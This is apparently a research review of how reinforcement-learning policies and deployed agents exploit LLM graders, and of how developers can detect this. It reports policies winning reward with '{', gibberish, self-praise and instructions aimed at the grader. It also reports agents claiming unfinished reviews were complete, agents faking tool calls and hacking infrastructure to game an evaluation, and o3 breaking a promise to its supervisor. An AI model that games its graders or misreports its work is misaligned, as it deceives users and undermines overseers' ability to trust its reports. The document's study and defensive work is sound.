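The 72B Qwen model did far worse than the 7B one. Asking graders to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the large model's average to 50.9% but raised the small one's to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the grader saw only the response and the reference answer, worked better on mathematics, cutting the large model's rate on grade-school problems from 87.6% to zero. On the two sets of general reasoning problems, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3%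 to 50.1% on the other. Graders also often need the question to judge answers to these problems at all.

The researchers retrained the grader using an existing set of 160,000 responses with yes-or-no labels, plus 20,000 new examples. To make the new examples, they sampled 20,000 questions from the existing set, had GPT-4o-mini answer them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each answer. A typical one is a statement that we need to find the sets A and B to solve the problem. They labelled all these sentences "no", checked that none matched a master key, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples. The penalty for each example is again a negative logarithm, here of the probability the model gives to the correct label.

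The retrained grader agreed with human verdicts about as well as the earlier grader, which had trained on the original 160,000 examples alone (Cohen's kappa was 0.90 against 0.91), so it had not simply become stricter. Ordinary training on the task accounted for most of the drop in the average acceptance rate, from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the 20,000 added sentences lowered it to 0.1%. The added sentences mattered more for the worst cases. On one of the two sets of general reasoning problems, they reduced acceptance of "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%.

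The labels in the original set came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which the master keys fooled two times out of three. This did little harm because the set consisted of ordinary responses, which that model judges well. The researchers labeled the new sentences based on how they had made them, so no one had to judge them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the retrained grader on fixed strings and did not let a policy search for new ones. They also note that phrases at the end of an answer, such as signs that the writer has checked the result, might lead graders to accept wrong answers. An agent's closing report is this kind of ending, and it usually follows real work, so a grader trained to reject empty answers may still accept it.

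### A more accurate grader that was easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained policies against their graders, and their results show why accuracy is a poor guide. Programs that use fixed rules to compare a mathematical answer with the reference are almost always right when they accept an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, mostly because of unusual formatting. The researchers therefore had a language model recheck every answer the rules had rejected.

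The policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks when a 1.5-billion-parameter model, not yet fine-tuned for grading, provided a second opinion, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the model for grading, which raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned grader rose sharply. To check whether the policy had really improved, the researchers sampled 1,000 problems for each saved version and had GPT-4o judge the answers. By that measure, the policy was getting worse. It had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long runs of gibberish. Its best version averaged 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone, and the training run eventually collapsed.

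They then tested both versions of the grader on 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The table shows the share of answers each version accepted for six of those kinds.

| Worthless answer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix asserting that the answer is correct, or similar | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Answer explanation | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
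| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Web or document formatting | 13.6% | 15.5% |
| Instructions aimed at the grader | 5.3% | 16.1% |

The first row, which is closest to an agent's false report, rose by 13 points. Fine-tuning halved the acceptance rate for gibberish, but the policy still exploited gibberish.

The untrained grader also accepted many of these answers, but the policy did not exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the grader's flaws. The exposure experiments offer a more specific explanation, because Lyu and colleagues compared these same two related graders. The fine-tuned grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%, although the fine-tuned grader was right more often on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). Worthless answers therefore rarely earned enough reward from the untrained grader to become common.

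Fine-tuning on ordinary answers does little to constrain how a grader treats "{", since hardly any ordinary answer resembles it. The grader can become more or less likely to accept "{" while its accuracy improves. This is probably why training on deliberately worthless examples helped in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

Another grader, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of the six categories above. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy on it, the reward stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's judgment throughout training. They argue that written reasoning gives an attacker something to manipulate, and that training only on the verdict teaches a model to ignore surface detail. xVerify also differs in its base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.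 The result is still a good reason to try a direct verdict when the task is to compare an answer with a reference. A grader that has to work through a long recording may need written reasoning.

### What a rubric can rule out

A developer who can't retrain the grader can change its instructions. For claims of success, the most useful rule is to give no credit for praise of the answer or for explanations of why it is good or how it meets the request. Describing the work is allowed, but the grader has to find the described result elsewhere in the record.

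Self-praise deserves its own rule because rewarding it can make a model worse. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a bonus of 0.5, on top of an ordinary grader's score, whenever it praised its own answer. After training on health questions, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before the training and 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus. Bonuses for particular words or for a blessing did less harm.

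An instruction to ignore self-praise works only if the grader follows it, so removing the praise before grading is safer. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what an environment will return, which began to praise its own predictions. Among other remedies, the developers had the model put its prediction between tags and passed only that part to the grader. They also took a fraction of the reward from a rule-based check, which wording cannot influence. An agent's message to the user is harder to remove because it is often part of the task. In that case, the developer can ask the grader to judge the outcome without the message, then judge the message separately for accuracy.

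A rubric can also be fitted to data. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, present a method called RubricForge, which improves the wording and leaves the grader itself unchanged:

1. Start from a general rubric and have the grader judge a small batch of attempts whose true outcomes are known.
2. Show a language model the attempts that the grader misjudged, with the correct labels, and ask for a better rubric. The new text must describe visible evidence and may not mention the label.
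3. Keep the new rubric if it matches the true outcomes of a separate set of attempts at least as often as the best one so far.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then freeze the best rubric.

On customer-service tasks, the procedure produced five criteria, including that the agent had fulfilled the request and that its tools had returned no errors. The researchers tested this rubric on 62 new attempts, 52 of which had failed. It passed 6 of the failures, a third fewer than the 9 that the general rubric passed, though Quinn and colleagues describe this as about half as many.

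The improvement comes from three airline conversations. In one, the booking tool replied that the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent described the savings from a downgrade it never made. A grader should catch exactly these kinds of errors, but if the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favor the same rubric a quarter of the time. On a set of shopping tasks, false passes fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

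With either rubric, the grader also recognised only 2 of the 10 successes, so three quarters of what it passed with the better rubric had failed. The grader was a 7-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might use the same text better. Adding four labelled examples to the general rubric, a popular shortcut, raised the false passes from 9 to 17.

### When the labels were wrong from the start

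All these methods treat the original labels as correct. RRM keeps the original winner, Crome and DynaCF keep the original preferences, and RubricForge searches for the rubric that best reproduces its labels. Those labels came from the true state of the database. If they had come from people who believed the agents' reports, the same search would have favoured rubrics that credit those reports.

In the opening example, the effect of the added cases depends heavily on who labels them. Suppose the original labellers judged 100,000 attempts by the message alone, and the developer adds 5,000 failures with the message and 5,000 successes without it. If the same labellers judge the new cases, every attempt with the message counts as a success, and the score in the conflicting case rises to 1. If the developer instead labels the new cases according to how they were made, the score falls to 0.38,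 close to the 0.32 that results when all the labels are correct.

That works only because the message was rarely wrong to begin with. If half of the original failures also showed the message, the conflicting case would contain 26,225 attempts labeled "success" and 4,750 labeled "failure", and the score would be 0.85. With correct labels on the same attempts, it would be 0.08. The added cases can't outweigh thousands of wrong labels, so the developer has to correct those first.

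Correcting wrong labels requires labellers who see the outcome. For a hotel booking, they would open the hotel's own list of reservations before reading the agent's report. For an edited file, they would open the file. The most efficient place to start is with attempts already labelled "success", because training reinforces false successes. If labellers check the outcomes of 200 of these and find 30 failures, about 15% of the success labels are wrong, and those 30 failures are the cases the training set most lacks.

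Some outcomes become visible only later, such as a refund that takes several days to reach a bank account. The developer can store the recording without a label, or with a provisional one, and add the final label when the outcome is known. The label should reflect what the agent was responsible for, since a hotel may cancel a valid booking. By the time delayed labels arrive, they describe an older policy's behavior, so they suit the next version of the reward model better than the current run. A brief search found no experiment that compares reward models trained on immediate and delayed labels.

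Even with correct labels, a reward model can't learn to detect failures that its input doesn't show, such as the missing eligibility checks in Mohammadi's experiment. If the check wasn't made in 30% of cases with identical records, the most accurate score for all of them is 0.7, and a policy that stops making the check will still receive 0.7.

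## What a policy learns from such a reward, and how to notice

A policy tends to exploit the errors that remain in its reward model, and the usual sign is that the reward keeps rising after real performance stops improving. This is easy to see in Atari games, where the game's own score measures how well the policy plays.

Ibarz and colleagues normally train the reward model and the policy together. As in Christiano and colleagues' method, the reward model learns from comparisons of short clips, and the annotator keeps receiving clips of the policy's latest behaviour during training. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 of them at the start. In most experiments, a program labelled each pair by comparing the true points in the two clips, so the labels were correct.

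In the frozen-model experiment mentioned earlier, a new policy was trained from scratch for 50 million steps on the reward model from the best run in each game. The new policy did not do significantly better than under joint training in any of the nine games, although a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose as the game score collapsed.

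A black background replaced the score in every frame, but these policies found other behaviour that the reward model overrated. Hiding an indicator therefore doesn't remove the need to watch the training run.

Ibarz and colleagues found that exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. Under joint training, once an exploit became common, the annotator saw clips of it and gave answers that lowered its predicted reward. The game score still dropped temporarily at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

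Collecting fresh labels is practical here because 6,800 comparisons take six to nine hours at three to five seconds each, the pace Christiano and colleagues reported for similar clips. Checking a hotel booking or a code change takes much longer. The labels must also reflect the outcome. In the Atari experiments, when human annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction, the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour under the resulting rewards.

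### A grader with a known weakness

With an ordinary grader, nobody knows in advance which weaknesses it has or what the correct score would have been. Wang and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their experiment with self-praise by adding a weakness of their own. Their training environment, CHERRL, computes

reward = ordinary grader's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second grader detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on the health questions of HealthBench. Only the total affected training, but the log kept the two parts separate.

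The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In a typical run, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The two exceptions were blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed structure on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in these cases for the policy to discover in time.

To date the onset without judging a curve by eye, they required two signals at once:

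- *Reward gap*: the average total reward minus the average ordinary score. Since each bonus adds 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned it.
- *Prevalence*: the share of answers with a total reward of at least 0.99 that show the feature, according to fixed text patterns.

They smoothed both signals over five steps and combined three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 combinations, they found the first step at which both signals reached their thresholds. They took the most common of these steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as its range.

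| Training data and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step (range) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
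| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |

Without any bonus, the trained models scored 33.3 on the instruction-following benchmark and 47.4 on the health benchmark. Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most harm. It left the model worse on both benchmarks than before training, when it had scored 31.7 on instruction-following.

The damage on VerInstruct did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, where the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. A language model grades Arena-Hard, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it favors some of the same features. A developer who checks one language-model grader with another may therefore see nothing wrong.

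### Why features of real success come first

The odds ratios in the table cover the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began, and count an answer as good if its ordinary score was above 0.5. Each ratio is the odds of finding a feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer. For example, if 10% of the other answers contain self-praise, an odds ratio of 0.53 means about 5.6% of good answers do.

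Training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. A feature that often accompanies good work therefore becomes more common while the policy is still learning the task, and the bonus then reinforces it further. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so the ordinary score initially discouraged it.

In both datasets, the higher a feature's odds ratio, the earlier its onset. Two sets of three would both line up this way by chance one time in 36, but the evidence is just six runs of one small model. The pattern also held when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 in some of the runs. Unlike the exposure measure described earlier, the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is at the start.

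An agent's claim of completion is probably much more strongly correlated with success than any of these features. If an agent claims success after 95% of its successes and 40% of its failures, the odds ratio is 19 / 0.67, or about 28. A grader that gives credit for the claim could therefore start rewarding false claims very early in training.

After its onset, an exploit seems to spread faster the more easily the policy can produce it. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The fixed structure took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it produced the structure in 66% of attempts and the others in 95 to 100%. Writing that a task is complete is at least as easy as praising an answer, so false claims of completion may also spread quickly.

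### Finding the onset from the logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards at each step, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the policy might be exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs, and looks for the step where it began to spread.

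The best version found the onset to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the fixed structure, it was 82 steps late but still within the range. Its errors totaled 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents that searched the same logs. A simpler monitor, which judged 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time and saw the policy's reasoning, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Showing it the reward didn't help.

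The agent read each log after training had ended, when the exploit was fully developed in the late answers. These results therefore show that it can identify when an exploit began, but they don't show that it could give early warning. All six logs contained exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

### When the exploit looks like ordinary work

CHERRL's features are easy to count once you know what to look for. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a less visible kind of exploitation by training small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The graders saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. Before training, Wang set each grader's pass mark so that the grader accepted 80% of correct answers, and kept it fixed. The table shows results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of the held-out problems at the start.

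| Grader | AUROC before training | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The error rates measured before training were far too low in every case. Most of the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions with a wrong set-or an arithmetic slip. In one that the Qwen2.5-7B grader accepted, a larger policy worked out every number correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

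Graders with a higher AUROC before training tended to be harder to fool. Across 12 pairings of policy and grader, the correlation between AUROC and how far the policy ended up fooling the grader was −0.69, though the 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a more accurate grader can be easier to exploit, because that grader had been fine-tuned, while Wang's were general models used as they were. Size alone is a poor guide, since the three largest graders in the table ended with false-positive rates between 47% and 89%.

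As a control, Wang trained both policies on the true answers. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points on held-out problems, so its lack of progress under the graders was due to their rewards. The smaller one gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. It still solved 32% of the problems after 150 steps on the true reward, so the weak graders probably caused its decline to 9%.

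Accuracy in the training log can also rise with little or no real improvement. With the Qwen2.5-7B grader, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training attempts, which are randomly sampled, rose from 23% to a peak of 47%. A test at step 50 found a gain of 14.7 points with random sampling, but only 2.6 points, possibly chance, when the policy always chose the most probable next token. Most of the rise came from the policy more often sampling the answers that were already its most likely. Training on the true answers produced the same effect, so it isn't a sign of exploitation either.

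### A routine for watching a run

A developer can watch for exploitation by testing saved versions of the policy on tasks where someone or something independent of the reward model checks the outcome:

1. Set aside a few hundred tasks with state checks or careful human labels. Run each saved version on them with the same sampling settings, and record the true success rate.
2. Score the same attempts with the reward model. Record the gap between the average reward and the true success rate, and the false-positive rate among failed attempts.
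3. Sort the failed attempts by what the agent reported: success, failure or neither.
4. Read some of the failures that earned the most reward and compare them with failures from the start of training.
5. Pause training if a limit chosen in advance is crossed on two successive checks.

Checks should be frequent at first. Wang tested the policy every 5 steps up to step 50 and every 10 steps after that. The two weakest graders had lost much of their resistance by about step 15.

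The gap needs careful reading because it changes with the success rate even if the grader stays the same. If s is the true success rate,

gap = (1 − s) × false-positive rate − s × (1 − recall)

A grader with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% produces a gap of 0.22 when the policy succeeds in 20% of attempts. If the policy later succeeds in 60% of attempts and the false-positive rate doubles to 60%, the gap falls to 0.18. The grader has become much easier to fool, but fewer attempts fail, so the gap is smaller. This is why the second step also records the false-positive rate.

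The true success rate alone isn't enough either, because under the Qwen2.5-7B grader it stayed at 33% while the false-positive rate tripled. A fitted network's scores have no natural pass mark, so the developer can choose one before training or track the AUROC on the same attempts.

For the third step, the change during training matters more than the starting level, which differed widely between Advani's two benchmarks. If the policy reports a growing share of its failures as successes while the tasks stay the same, the grader may be rewarding claims of success.

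The stopping limit should allow for chance. Suppose the grader passed 28% of 200 failed attempts before training. If the rate is measured again later on another 200 failures, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a reasonable limit is 37%, two standard errors above the starting rate. The true success rate, measured on 200 tasks, has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so a fall of less than 7 points may be noise.

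After a pause, the developer goes back to the last version from before the rise, retrains the reward model on correctly labeled examples of the new exploits, and repeats the exposure audit before resuming.

The records this routine relies on must be out of the agent's reach. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. The evaluation group METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96. The agents had expected the scorer to read their transcripts.

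### False claims by deployed agents

Deployed agents also report success they haven't achieved, but their users can't see the rewards behind this behaviour. OverclaimBench, the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, gives the most detailed picture. The agents had to prepare a one-page brief from a collection of files in each of five scenarios, such as planning a software team's work or vetting mathematical proofs. The commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, and the agents were prompted to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

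In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left files unopened. Smyth and colleagues call a report on such a review misleading if it claims the review was complete or doesn't mention the unopened files, and 80.4% of these reports were misleading. The table shows how much the models differed.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
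| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

If a monitor counted only explicit false claims, Grok-4.6 would appear to be by far the most honest model here, although three quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. A developer should therefore separately record cases where a model doesn't disclose that its review is incomplete.

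Runs whose reports disclosed a gap missed 77% of the planted defects, compared with 58% for runs that were falsely reported as complete. The honest reports gave users a reason to look further, even though they didn't come from better reviews.

Making agents do more of the work didn't make them more honest about what they left undone. In a further 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, extra copies that each take part of the job. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The number of misleading reports still fell from about 276 to 183.

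These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus.

Developers' own measurements can differ greatly from benchmark results. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic asked models to summarise coding sessions with failing tests and missing features. The share of dishonest summaries was 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of its incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. One possible reason is that a failing test is visible in the session, while an unopened file leaves no error message.

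A brief search found no comparable figure for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, but this refers to system prompts that tell the model to assert something it knows to be false, not to claims that a task is complete.

### Do such rewards cause the false claims?

OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, so its explanation is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess, but it isn't a controlled comparison.

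As a remedy, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure. Three GPT-5.6 models released after that change still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. But those reviews were possible to complete, so learning to admit that a task is impossible may not have taught the models to admit that they left a possible one unfinished.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They studied saved versions of o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. A statement in the prompt about the grader's wishes might have seemed implausible or revealed the test, so they changed the model's beliefs in a different way:

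1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what was rewarded, never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.
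3. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader is said to reward completion | Promise broken if the grader is said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded. It was not simply less honest, because it kept its promise more often than the early version when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty. The researchers saw the same pattern in a second test that involved falsifying reports.

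The model also had to choose between neutral coding styles, with the grader preferring one style and users, the leadership or the law preferring another. As training went on, the model sided with the grader more, while its choices between the other parties changed little. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and uncertain in the other two. In a separate experiment, models that had learned to cheat on tests were also more sensitive to the grader's preferences than the original models. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

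The method mostly worked on models trained to please a known party. It correctly identified models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but in three of four tests, a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that follows the grader rather than its developers. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about how its environment was graded as capabilities training went on. But breaking a promise is different from reporting unfinished work as finished, and the released o3 also went through safety training.

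In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes what he saw as a user, mostly on long, difficult tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often skipped the parts that were harder to do and to check, then listed their achievements as if the work were complete. In one case, he asked a model to convert existing code to a different way of running tasks. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the old tests still passed.

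Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and tentatively attributes it to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks. He also noticed that Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context. Length penalties or cut-off attempts in training could have taught it to stop early, even if no grader had accepted a false report. That would explain why it left work unfinished better than why it claimed the work was finished.

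When he asked directly whether it had completed the instructions, the model usually answered at once that it hadn't. The information was therefore available to it, which makes an honest mistake less likely. But his account is one person's experience with two models, on tasks he chose partly because they were difficult.

Smyth and colleagues offer a rival explanation that doesn't require a grader that rewards false reports of success. If the training tasks were easy enough, the models may always have done the work they reported. "Do the task" and "report that the task is done" would then have earned the same reward, and a model that learned the second goal would have behaved perfectly until it was given a task too long or tedious to finish. A reward model has the same problem when confirmation messages in its training data are never wrong, because it can learn to score the message instead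 of the success.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If graders rewarded false reports of success, the developer has to give the graders better evidence. If reported success and actual success always coincided in the training tasks, even a perfect grader would not have helped, and the developer has to add harder tasks on which some attempts fail.

### An experiment that could decide

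A developer could distinguish the explanations by training copies of one model in three ways and testing them all on long reviews like those in OverclaimBench. The table shows how training should change the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews.

| Training | If graders reward false reports | If training never separates doing from reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, with a state check as the reward | No rise | Rise |
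| Hard tasks, with a grader that trusts the agent's report | Rise | Rise |
| Hard tasks, with a state check as the reward | No rise | No rise |

The first row is decisive because no false report ever earns a reward on easy tasks with a sound check, so any increase in false reports must come from how the policy generalises. The second row shows whether a grader that accepts false reports adds to the effect, and both explanations could be partly right. The third row tests whether reinforcement learning on long tasks causes false reports for some other reason.

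The model would have to complete the easy tasks almost always, and the test would have to count only gaps that the agent could have known about from its own record. With 200 incomplete reviews per group, a difference between 50% and 65% would be about three standard errors. Each group would also need several training runs, because otherwise a chance result in one run could look like an effect of the reward.

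To test an existing model, a developer could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues and train two copies of it. One would learn from documents in which the grader rewards reports that admit gaps, and the other from documents in which the grader rewards reports that look complete. If the copies' false claims on the same reviews differed greatly, the model would be adjusting its reports to what it has learned the grader rewards. If they barely differed, a fixed habit would be more likely. This test takes much less compute than new training runs, but it would not show how the behaviour arose.

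A second report could reveal whether the model has information about the gap between what it claimed and what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a model that writes a separate "confession" after its main answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admissions there don't lower the main answer's reward. Suppose an agent claims a complete review in its main report but lists the unopened files in its confession. This would show that the agent had the information and left it out of the report the user reads, rather than simply failing to keep track of its work.
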